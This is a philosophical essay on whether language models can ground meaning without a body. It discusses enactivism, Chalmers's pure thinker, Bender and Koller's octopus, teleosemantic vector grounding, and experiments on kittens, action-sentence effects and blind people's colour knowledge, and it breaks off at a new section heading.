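Sense-making explains how something can be good or bad for a creature, but it is less clear that it explains how a creature can be *wrong*. If a harmless substance with no food value attracts a bacterium as sugar does, the bacterium wastes its effort, but Hutto and Myin could deny that it has made a mistake about what is in the water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the radical branch of enactivism, which includes Hutto, Myin and the philosopher Anthony Chemero, has also challenged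 the notion of sense-making.

### Which claims compete with representationalism?

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro sorts claims about embodiment into three theses. One of them, *replacement*, is the claim that cognitive science should replace notions such as representation and symbol with others. It competes directly with representationalism. Varela, Thompson and Rosch fall into this group, as does Dreyfus in his account of skills.

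*Conceptualization* holds that a creature's body limits the concepts it can acquire. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, for example, think that a spherical creature would lack some human concepts, because those concepts draw on the experience of standing upright. A representationalist can accept this, because the view assumes that there are representations and says that their content depends on the body. Harnad also keeps inner representations and wants to anchor them.

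*Constitution* holds that the body, and perhaps some of the world, is part of the cognitive system and not just something that affects it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is an ingredient. The thesis concerns where cognition happens and leaves open whether it involves representations. Its best-known example depends on one. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in his notebook, and Andy Clark and Chalmers argue that the entry does the same job as a memory in somebody else's brain. Shapiro points out that this argument fits poorly with the rest of embodied cognition. If only the job matters, any material that can do it will suffice, and a body is one option among others.

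Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that many arguments for constitution rest on a fallacy. The body or a notebook may interact closely with a thinking brain, but that doesn't show that thinking goes on there. A bowling ball spins because of how it interacts with the surface of the alley, but the spinning doesn't extend into the alley. Defenders answer that they don't count every interaction. They leave out the noise a pencil makes but include the marks on the paper, because the writer reads the marks and thinks again. Defenders also distinguish between being part of a system and being a place where the process happens, since a neuron is part of a brain but doesn't think by itself.

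Adams and Aizawa's objection gives a network without a body less support than it might seem to. Even if sensing and moving are only causes of thought, thought may be impossible without them, just as a scone won't rise without the oven's heat. A defender of the network must show that another cause could take their place. Adams and Aizawa also require cognitive states to have content of their own, not content borrowed from human readers, which is why they exclude Otto's notebook. Harnad would exclude a language model's symbols for much the same reason.

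### The case against language models

Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, argues that a science of cognition must focus on humans as embodied, social animals. He accepts that language models are intelligent if intelligence is the ability to solve complex and demanding problems, which he thinks computers have been able to do for years. *AI not intelligent like its maker* (University of Cincinnati, 2023) reports his objection that the models don't know what their sentences mean and "don't give a damn". In his view, people care about their survival and the world they live in because they are living beings, surrounded by other people and a culture.

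Adding a camera would therefore not meet Chemero's objection, which is that a network lacks a life. Some of his other complaints have little to do with bodies. He says that models make things up, but he also says that AI can lie "like its maker", and its maker has a body. He says that models need far more training than people do, but engineers might reduce the number of words a system needs without making anything that cares.

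In 2024 Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann, cognitive scientists who work in the enactive tradition, applied the objection to language. They argued that language is something people do with one another, which involves their bodies, their participation in a shared activity and the risks they run. Text is a product of this activity, and even a very large collection of it could not capture a language, because a language is not a finished object. They compared language models with aircraft, which fly differently from birds. On their view, making a language model does not explain how people talk, just as designing an aircraft does not explain how birds fly.

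The comparison supports Birhane and McGann's view that a model is not a theory of human language, but with it they may concede more than they want, because an airliner does fly. Someone could grant that people and models produce language in entirely different ways and still ask whether the model's sentences mean anything to it. To rule out that they do, Birhane and McGann need the stronger claim that meaning consists in taking part in a shared and risky activity.

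*Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a paper on language models and embodied cognition, argues that the models present enactivists with a dilemma. Theories of embodied cognition had long held that only a living being's perspective makes fluent and relevant talk possible. Now that language models can talk this way, either they make sense of things without a living body, or such talk never required sense-making. Chemero's position fits the second option better. Enactivists who take that option have to give up a prediction of their theory, because fluent and relevant talk would no longer be evidence of a living perspective.

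### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers argues against the claim that thinking requires having had, at some time, the capacity to sense. His main argument is that a being could think without any senses at all. He also defines sensing broadly enough to include a language model's text input. Input from outside, sensory experience and picture-like inner states normally go together, and he counts any one of them as sensing.

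Avicenna described something close to this in the eleventh century. His floating man comes into existence fully grown, in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching, yet he is aware that he exists. He still has the capacity to see and feel. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses and lacks even mental imagery. It might begin with arithmetic, judging that one and one make two and later proving that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that we should accept what seems conceivable as possible unless we have a reason not to.

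Chalmers then considers arguments against the possibility of a pure thinker. Some psychologists hold that concepts consist partly of sensory representations, and some philosophers hold that what a person thinks depends partly on their surroundings. Others say it depends partly on the body or on action. Chalmers argues that the evidence in each case supports such a claim about some thought, but ruling out a pure thinker would require the claim to hold for all thought. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist who traces human concepts to the senses, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.

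Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would miss a lot. It could have the concepts of cause, law, truth and itself, and could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts, but it could not fully grasp what red or pain is. Its idea of space would be at best mathematical. He thinks a being that could also exchange text with others would do much better, because their words would let it think about particular things and people.

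Arithmetic is the weak spot in Chalmers's argument, because a pocket calculator also gets from "1 + 1" to "2", and few people would say that it thinks about numbers. Chalmers doesn't offer a theory of what separates thinking about numbers from merely calculating, though he is sympathetic to the idea that abstract concepts get their content from the role they play in reasoning. That is plausible for "and" or "two", but for "horse" it seems to raise the same problem as Harnad's dictionary, in which every symbol has a place among the others and the learner still doesn't know what any of them is about. Harnad and Chalmers may disagree less than they seem to, since Harnad's best examples are visible things and Chalmers's aren't.

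Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, also gives a simpler answer to the objection from missing senses, which is that developers can combine language models with vision and control of a body. Neither answer does much to rebut Thompson or Chemero. Chalmers spends only a few lines on the enactive claim, mostly to say that arithmetic may require mental action but hardly requires the ability to move, and he sets aside arguments that thought requires biology. A pure thinker could prove theorems with nothing at stake for it, and an enactivist would deny that this was thinking.

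## Can training on text connect words to things?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that training on text can't connect words to things. In their example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies that it sounds like a great idea, because B reacted that way to other inventions. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

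The story's prediction about performance has turned out to be wrong, since language models have processed enough text about bears to give sensible advice about them. But Bender and Koller's main claim depends on a premise about meaning, not on performance. They define *form* as any observable realization of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. A language model's training text consists only of form. They argue that a learner given only one side of a relation can't learn the relation, however much of that side it gets.

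Some philosophers deny that the text is so one-sided. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) that a model's input consists of words with a history of being used to refer to things. People today can refer to Napoleon without having met him because a chain of earlier uses of his name connects them to him. The octopus is also at the end of such a chain, so its "coconut" may refer to coconuts even if it couldn't tell one from a cannonball. This may be right about the words the octopus sends. But a photocopier also passes on words with such a history, without anything inside it being about coconuts, so the argument doesn't show that anything inside the octopus is about them.

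### Five things called grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (posted in 2023, published in a journal in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply Harnad's question about symbols to vectors, the lists of numbers that language models compute over. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things outside language, regardless of how users interpret them. They think so, but they don't claim that such a model understands anything or is conscious.

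They argue that researchers use "grounding" for five different things. For an inner representation of the word "dog", these would be:

- *Referential grounding* connects the representation to dogs.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to inner representations of how dogs look, sound and feel.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers do when they make sure they mean the same thing by "dog".
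- *Epistemic grounding* connects it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding solves the problem, because other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. Even Harnad's solution, which connects words to sensory images, works only if something already connects images of dogs to dogs. In Harnad's account, the images come from light that real animals reflect into an eye. But then the causal link to the animals grounds the words, and it isn't obvious that such a link has to run through an eye. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.

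### One mushroom, two kinds of training

Their two conditions for referential grounding come from teleosemantics, which holds that a state's content depends on what selection or training shaped the state to do. First, the state must carry information about some feature of the world through a causal connection, which can be long and indirect. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state *because* it carries that information, which the system then uses.

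The death cap, a mushroom that destroys the liver, is a convenient test case. The skin of its cap peels off, which according to an old and false folk rule means that it is safe to eat. Suppose a language model has an inner state, P, that becomes active when a text is about a poisonous mushroom.

P meets the causal condition. People ate death caps and fell ill, other people wrote about it, and their writing shaped the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with what most people know about enriched uranium, which they have only heard or read about. If the comparison holds, it casts doubt on Bender and Koller's premise, because form carries information about the world it was used to describe. But the causal condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its causes.

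The condition about selection is harder to meet if the model has only learned to predict text. At each step, training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The error signal for each token is

probability the model gave it − (1 if it came next, otherwise 0)

A positive signal lowers the token's score and a negative one raises it. Suppose the text so far is "A death cap that peels is", and the model gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.7 and "safe" 0.2. The passage comes from an inaccurate guidebook, and the next word is "safe". The signals are 0.7 for "poisonous" and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "safe", so training makes the model more likely to produce "safe" next time. This improves the model's prediction of the text, but the calculation uses only the model's probabilities and the actual next word, with no information about the mushroom itself.

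Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting tokens is a task defined within language. They call it the model's *proximate* function and argue that it can serve an *ultimate* function that concerns the world. There are far more ways to write about a mushroom than facts about whether it is poisonous, so a model with limited capacity predicts better by tracking the facts than by memorizing passages. If most guidebooks are right, training may have kept P because it tracks poisonous mushrooms.

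Their best evidence is the network that learned Othello from lists of moves, and they make the claim only for limited domains like that one. They are right to be cautious, because the network trained on random games that were never played with physical discs on a board. Its states can be about the positions in those games, but hardly about physical objects. Writing about mushrooms is also much less orderly than Othello. It includes folklore, fiction and lies, and a text predictor has to predict these as well as the truth.

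Now suppose developers train the model further to answer truthfully. They ask it whether a death cap is safe if it peels, and collect two answers: "Yes, peeling shows that it's safe" and "No, it could kill you". Raters told to judge only accuracy prefer the second. The developers then adjust the weights to make answers like the second more likely and those like the first less likely. If P helped produce the second answer, this tends to preserve or strengthen P's influence. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, P now has the function of tracking poisonous mushrooms, because success depends on the mushrooms and not on what guidebooks usually say. If P stays off for a death cap and the model recommends eating it, P has misrepresented the mushroom. The model can make many such mistakes and still have grounded states.

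In 2024 the philosopher Grindrod objected that this extra training is too marginal to make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is irrelevant, because quite simple animals have meaningful states. That seems right, but their appeal to history has a strange consequence. They imagine a model trained only to predict text that happens to end up with exactly the same weights as one that raters also helped to train. Any state that owes its grounding to the raters is grounded only in the second model. In a third model, whose random starting weights match by chance, no state is grounded, although a little further training would begin to change that.

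All three models would answer every question the same way, and any probe or edit of their activations would give the same result in each. So if history matters this much, experiments on a finished network can show what information a state carries and what effects it has, but to find out what the state is about, researchers would also need to know how the network was trained.

### Why a body is neither necessary nor sufficient

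If a model trained only on text can meet both conditions, grounding doesn't require a body or any input besides text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that having a body or other senses is not enough for grounding. CLIP, a network that learns which caption belongs to which picture, has a causal link to the things in its photographs. But its training rewards only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything else. SayCan combines a language model that proposes steps with a separate controller that moves a robot. Nobody adjusts the language model's weights when the robot fails, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. However, they think grounding can improve when training adjusts a network according to the results of its own movements.

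Their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with what they say about text prediction. People usually caption a photograph with what is in it, so a state that tracks dogs helps CLIP match photographs to captions for much the same reason that P helps with predicting text. If efficient prediction can give a state a function that concerns the world, efficient matching presumably can too.

In a 2026 commentary on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the most interesting cases are now models trained on images, language and movement together, where training keeps some states because they help the system act successfully. They also ask which part has content in an AI agent that combines a language model with memory and tools. Theories of content developed for animals may not suit networks, and a network's contents may be "alien". For example, P might track a category that overlaps with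 poisonous mushrooms in the training text but matches no human concept. That would complicate their argument, because raters see only the answers, and an alien category could produce the same approved answers as a familiar one.

### The frog and the rater

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects inner states but asks what it selects them for. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so the detector's mistakes have consequences in the same world it responds to, and for the frog itself. In a language model, what it responds to and what corrects it are separate. The training material is text, the standard of accuracy comes from human raters, and the job is to produce suitable language. The raters know about the world, but the model receives only a signal about how good its text was. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection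 to the world from the raters.

He also distinguishes causal *ancestry* from causal *coupling*. The frog's cell is coupled to the fly because it stops firing when the fly goes away, whereas P would go on working as before if every death cap vanished. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing.

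A model that had been told it was on Mars would probably give better advice, but the example has a more basic problem. A state can be meaningful without a live connection to what it is about. A sailor who comes home after twenty years has outdated beliefs about the price of bread, and they are wrong because they are still about the price of bread. People can also think about Napoleon, even though he is dead and their thoughts can't vary with what he does.

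Cojocariu could reply that the sailor has many other thoughts directly connected to the world, while the model has none. This is a better objection, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world makes it substantially different from animals. But if the model lacks only direct contact, a camera might supply it, and Cojocariu rejects that remedy. He thinks grounding is something organisms achieve in experience, through a series of encounters that matter to them. His argument has now shifted from a technical problem with teleosemantics to something close to Thompson's view that nothing can matter to a system that doesn't have to keep itself alive.

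This view is hard to check against evidence, because Cojocariu holds that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently good use of language. He reports that sentences about particular encounters, such as "the dog jumped onto the couch", form tighter clusters in models' vector spaces than general ones, such as "dogs are social animals". He predicted this because he thinks speakers' experience of the world leaves traces in their text. But his opponents also think text carries such traces, so they would expect the same result.

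### Who decides what counts as success?

Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the 2026 post, objects that people judge a language model's success, as they do for any device they tune. This alone doesn't seem to rule out meaning. A sniffer dog's handler decides that finding explosives counts as success, and explosives make no other difference to the dog's life, yet whatever state in the dog responds to them seems to be about explosives. Cojocariu would say that the dog was already in touch with the world before anyone trained it. That may be right, but then the problem is again what kind of creature is being trained, rather than who sets the standard.

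However, the sniffer dog comparison also reveals a weakness in the case for language models. The handler hid the explosives and knows where they are, while a rater rewards what she *believes* to be true. If she believes the folklore about peeling, training will favour the wrong answer. P might therefore have the function of tracking what raters believe about mushrooms, which mostly agrees with the facts. A similar puzzle is whether a frog's detector is about bugs or small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that the raters were instructed to reward truth, but the weights change in response to what the raters approve, not what they were told to approve. For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by having a program check the answer, for example by running the model's code, but no program can check claims about mushrooms in this way.

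Kryszak's example of a device is the PID controller, a standard piece of engineering that keeps ovens hot and cars at a steady speed. It computes the error, which is the difference between the target and the measured value, and sets its output to

(a × error) + (b × sum of past errors) + (c × rate of change of the error)

Engineers tune a, b and c until the controller behaves well. Suppose it keeps a room at 20 °C while the walls lose 800 watts of heat. Once the temperature is steady, the error and its rate of change are both zero, so the sum of past errors has to produce all 800 watts. If an open window raises the loss to 1,200 watts, the room cools, errors accumulate, and the output from that sum climbs to 1,200 watts. The controller has no sensor for heat loss, but it contains a state that comes to match the heat loss. Engineers include that state because it compensates for such changes.

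So the controller seems to meet both conditions. Someone who thinks thermostats represent temperature can accept this, and will probably say that the stored sum represents heat loss, but anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the conditions. Engineers planned what the stored sum would do, while nobody planned P, but that kind of difference didn't seem to matter for the firing pin of a gun. The comparison mainly makes it less important whether a language model has grounded states. If a heater's controller can have them, a language model can too without being anything like a mind, as Coelho Mollo and Millière have said all along.

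### Borrowed grounding, or no problem at all

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They describe two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. In the first, a person consults reliable writing and interprets it. In the second, the person turns the question into a prompt and interprets the model's output. They define a hallucination as any claim that the model's route yields and the human route doesn't. If the human route yields "death caps are poisonous" and "death caps damage the liver", a model that gives only the first claim is incomplete but sound, while one that adds "peeled death caps are safe" is hallucinating.

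Under this definition, a model that repeats a mistake from the reliable writing has produced a falsehood but not a hallucination, an odd result that Floridi and colleagues accept. The definition is also demanding when a prompt is ambiguous. "Where is Paris?" may refer to the capital of France or a town in Texas, so a model that can't tell which one the user means is certain to avoid hallucinating only if it keeps to claims that are correct for both.

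Their verdict on grounding depends less on the mathematics than on how they draw the diagram. An arrow for direct experience of the world starts from the person, but none starts from the model, and the user's interpretation turns the model's output into claims. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that the model has no direct experience. They would object to the last step, because they think some outputs are about the world regardless of who reads them, while the diagram assumes that none are. Both sides give almost the same causal account, but they disagree about whether a connection to the world that comes entirely through other people belongs to the model or is only borrowed from them.

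In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) argues that language models have no grounding problem to solve. He traces the problem to the theory that the mind is a computer working on symbols, which would need something to give its symbols meaning. He thinks the problem arises for ordinary language only if one assumes questionable theories of meaning. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) explains his alternative view that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, and that those norms leave traces in text that a model can learn.

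This works well for a word like "checkmate", whose use the rules of chess more or less settle, but less well for "death cap". The norms for using that word include applying it to certain mushrooms in a wood and not picking them, and only part of this practice takes place in writing. Birhane and McGann also think of language as something people do together, but they conclude the opposite because a model doesn't take part in the activity. So a theory of meaning as use doesn't show that models use words meaningfully without an account of how much of the practice a speaker must join.

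### Matching words to pictures without a key

Another argument starts from the structure that different networks share. Suppose a text network's vectors for "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.8, those for "cat" and "truck" 0.1, and those for "dog" and "truck" 0.3. An image network, trained separately, has vectors for three kinds of picture. A and B have a similarity of 0.15, A and C of 0.35, and B and C of 0.75. These similarities are enough to match the words to the pictures, without showing either network a word and a picture together. The only matching that puts the similarities in the same order pairs "cat" with B, "dog" with C and "truck" with A, so A should be the pictures of trucks.

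*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) collects evidence that real networks share structure in this way. Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model to a language model without any paired examples. The resulting classifier correctly named 51.1% of the pictures in a standard ten-category test, where guessing would get 10%. Aho and colleagues studied word learning with a program that had to match two new words to two new images. It was right about 80% of the time when given about 21 word-image pairs beforehand, and about 90% of the time when given 83. Guessing would get 50%. Comparisons with the brain are less striking. The similarities between words in two language models had correlations of only about 0.06 and 0.09 with those in brain recordings of people listening to stories.

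If structure carries over this well, the octopus might after all have worked out which unlabelled photographs from the islands showed bears. Some researchers suggest that networks converge because they are all approaching a fundamental level of reality, rather like Plato's forms. Ramidi and Scharp reject this because the shared structure might instead come from the training algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people produced all the data.

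Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, had already criticized Anders Søgaard's proposal to ground a language model's words by matching them to image vectors. He objects that the methods used to align the two spaces contaminate the result with meaning from outside. Matching without paired examples seems to avoid the most obvious kind of contamination, although researchers still chose the ten categories. Eichholtz also argues that the vectors lack the right history, and that a shared structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

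The 51.1% result supports his view that shared structure is not sufficient to make a word refer to something. Researchers count the other 48.9% of the pictures as mistakes because they already know what words like "cat" refer to. If the best structural match determined what "cat" refers to, the word would refer to whatever it was matched with, and no match could be a mistake. Shared structure looks more like a way to find out what a word refers to than like what makes it refer. Even a perfect match would only connect words to image vectors, and we would still need to explain how those vectors are connected to cats.

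### Paris, France and Paris, Texas

Rhee thinks the whole debate relies on too simple an idea of reference. Philosophers talk of a word "hooking onto" a thing, as if by a single link, but nobody can inspect such a link in another person. We decide that someone is referring to Paris because they can describe it, tell it apart from other places, draw conclusions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls this pattern a *referential profile*. People build theirs partly from perception and memory. A language model could have only a derivative kind, built in training from the traces of human profiles in text.

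Rhee also tries to explain how a network would use a profile. The model turns the text so far into a vector and compares it with a vector for each possible next token by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. In a toy version with two numbers per vector, "France" is (2, 0) and "Texas" is (0, 2). After a passage about the Louvre, the words "Paris is a city in" might produce the vector (0.9, 0.1). This gives "France" a score of 1.8 and "Texas" 0.2, which become probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17 if these are the only options. After a passage about a ranch near Dallas, the same words might produce (0.2, 0.8), which gives "Texas" a probability of 0.77. The word "Paris" has no fixed link to either place in this calculation, and the rest of the passage determines which profile is active.

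Profiles are a more realistic picture of how models handle names than a single hook, and they make reference a matter of degree. The octopus could form a thin profile for "coconut" and hardly any for "bear". But the octopus's critics can accept the whole calculation and call it a good way of continuing text. Rhee suggests that many hallucinations come from activating the wrong profile, but nothing in the calculation makes a profile wrong. If someone asks about the mayor of Paris, France, and the model describes the mayor of Paris, Texas, the answer is wrong because of what the person meant, and Bender and Koller said that what a speaker means is missing from the text.

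## Do concepts depend on sensing and moving?

Experiments can help show how much of what people know about mushrooms or kicking comes from having a body, which arguments about reference don't settle. The conceptualization thesis is that a creature's body limits the concepts it can acquire. On a strong version, nothing without a body has concepts at all. On a weak version, some concepts are merely poorer without the right kind of sensing or moving. Experiments on people and animals can't test the strong version directly, because all the subjects have bodies. But such experiments can test whether someone who lacks a particular sense or limb also lacks the concepts that seem to depend on it.

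### The kittens on the carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked freely, while the other rode in a device linked to the first and saw much the same scenes without walking. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so.

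In 1970 Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether riding had just made these kittens slow to react to anything they saw. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. On the cliff, the same kitten succeeded with its "walking" eye and failed with its "riding" eye, so a general slowness to react can't explain the result. This fits O'Regan and Noë's view that seeing depends on learning how movement changes what the eyes receive.

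However, other researchers had trouble replicating the original experiment, and walking may not have been the important factor. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, but kittens that got similar light and had nothing interesting to look at did not. Walk's team concluded that the passive kittens in the original experiment had probably failed because they weren't paying attention.

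Under either explanation, the experiments support a claim about visually guided movement, but neither the strong nor the weak claim about concepts. The cliff tests whether a kitten uses sight to guide its steps, and a kitten that fails might still recognize its mother or its food.

### Replaying experience

In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou first set out what is now the best-known theory of how human concepts could depend on the body. As Barsalou (2026) explains in *Grounded Cognition*, when someone sees, strokes and enjoys a dog, memory stores some of the brain states involved in seeing, moving and feeling. The brain can later partly replay these states when no dog is present, which he calls a simulation. Many such memories, perhaps linked to the word "dog", make up the concept. Someone who wonders whether a dog will fit in the car might partly re-create how big dogs look and how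 it feels to lift one.

Barsalou argues against *amodal* symbols, which have no particular connection to any sense, like the word "dog" in a computer program. He still accepts mental representation. In his view, the replayed states represent dogs and can do everything that classical theories use symbols for, including combining concepts into new ones.

Brain imaging gives this theory some support. Van Elk, Slors and Bekkering (2010), in *Embodied Language Comprehension Requires an Enactivist Paradigm of Cognition*, review studies in which parts of the brain's motor system became active when people read verbs for actions such as kicking. In some of these studies, the active parts were those that control the relevant limb. Words for animals or fruit were associated with more activity in visual areas. Behavioural evidence also supports the theory. For example, people are faster to confirm that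 something has a certain taste if the previous question was about taste rather than sound.

But a brain scan can't show whether someone needs the motor activity to understand the verb. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that this activity may come after understanding. They proposed that a person grasps the meaning of "kick" in an amodal form, and activity then spreads to the motor system because the two are connected. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but they didn't need to salivate to hear it. Motor activity could still add detail to a concept, so this account is compatible with the weak claim.

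The two theories predict different effects from disrupting the motor system. If motor activity is part of understanding "kick", disrupting it should make the word harder to understand. The results that van Elk and colleagues review don't settle the matter. In some studies, magnetic stimulation revealed early effects in the motor system as people read about actions. In others, effects appeared only late, or only when people deliberately imagined moving. Evidence from patients with brain damage was inconclusive, and no one had directly shown that reading a verb activates exactly the same motor areas as performing the action. Van Elk and colleagues think the activity reflects practical skills rather than an inner replay, but that interpretation doesn't show that the activity is necessary for understanding.

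Barsalou replies that there is little, if any, compelling evidence for amodal symbols in the brain. This is a fair challenge to Mahon and Caramazza's positive account, but it doesn't make the brain scans evidence that motor activity is part of understanding.

### Pens that move towards you

The action-sentence compatibility effect seemed to show a closer link between language and movement. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others described movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). People answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body. In the first experiment, the 35 participants answered faster when the two directions matched. The effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. According to *Spatial and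 Motor Aspects in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"*, the original work found the effect for abstract sentences as well as concrete ones.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated the test in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. The team published its plan in advance and said it would treat any effect below 2.5% as negligible. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed another key. The colour of a square on the screen determined whether that key was nearer to them or farther away. After exclusions, 1,278 people remained.

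No laboratory found a reliable effect. The 903 participants at the laboratories with native English speakers took these times, in milliseconds, to lift their finger:

| | Hand moves towards body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The average was 1,935 both when the directions matched (1,928 and 1,942) and when they didn't (1,929 and 1,941). The statistical analysis estimated the effect to be between −0.6% and +0.4%.

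Some embodiment researchers aren't convinced. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, points out that the results in almost every laboratory had two peaks, as if some people were faster when the directions matched and others were slower. It adds that the procedure was complicated, because the required direction could change on every trial. This might explain why the average was zero. But the original theory predicted that matching would help, so its defenders would need to predict who will show which effect and test that prediction.

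The failure removes a well-known piece of evidence that the motor system plays a role in understanding, but it doesn't affect the brain-imaging results. Even a reliable effect would have given the weak claim only some support and the strong claim almost none, because it could be explained in other ways. *Sentence-based mental simulations* suggests that people might react to the last words they read, such as "to you", rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence. Mahon and Caramazza could also explain the effect as activity that spreads to the motor system after understanding.

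### People born without hands

If people understand hand actions by silently imitating them (motor simulation), people who have never had hands should have trouble understanding them. The evidence is mostly against this prediction. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* summarizes earlier studies in which people who could not imitate hand actions understood them as accurately and as fast as other people did, with very similar brain networks. The paper also found that people with facial paralysis from birth can recognize facial expressions efficiently, but notes that they might have developed unusually good vision to compensate, and that other people may still use motor simulation.

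There is also some evidence that the motor system helps. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that people born without upper limbs recognized mimed hand actions as efficiently as other participants. But the study also concludes that simulating an action with the matching body part helps when the action is hard to make out, so having hands may still be an advantage in those conditions.

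One case also calls into question a common test for motor simulation. In the hand laterality task, people look at pictures of hands in various positions and say whether each is a left or right hand. They take longer when the position would be awkward to adopt, and psychologists usually infer that they are imagining the movement. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man, DC, who was born without upper limbs and has no phantom sensations of them. He was as fast and accurate as the other participants, and awkward positions slowed him down too. He can't have been using a motor programme for hands he never had, so the slowdown can occur without motor simulation. This weakens the inference that other people who show it are simulating the movement.

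These findings are a problem for the claim that understanding an action requires being able to perform it. They don't refute the claim that concepts require a body of some kind, because the participants could see and could move other parts of their bodies.

### What blind people know about colour

Blindness tests the same idea for vision. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many people born blind know how colours are related, for example that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. No sense other than sight detects colour, so they must have learned most of this from language. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

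Blind people's knowledge of appearance has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups. A sighted person might put lemons with bananas because both are yellow, but a blind person who knows their colour may have no reason to.

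Blind and sighted people's concepts seem to differ most for animals, which people often see but rarely touch. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people mimed words and listed features. The two groups shared a lot of knowledge, and differed most in the details of animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that the two groups disagreed with each other more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar a swamp is to a bay. Yet people born blind had brain regions specialized for living things. The paper adds that sighted people in industrialized societies tend to compare animals by their looks, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. Blind people's judgements about birds are therefore not necessarily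 worse because they differ from those of sighted people.

This is reasonably good evidence for a modest version of the weak claim, that people without vision know less about some details of how things look. It also shows that language can teach people a good deal about a quality they have never sensed. But blind people learn language while touching things, moving around and talking to others. Someone who holds the strong claim could say that this bodily experience gives blind people a foundation a network lacks.

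### Asking language models about flowers

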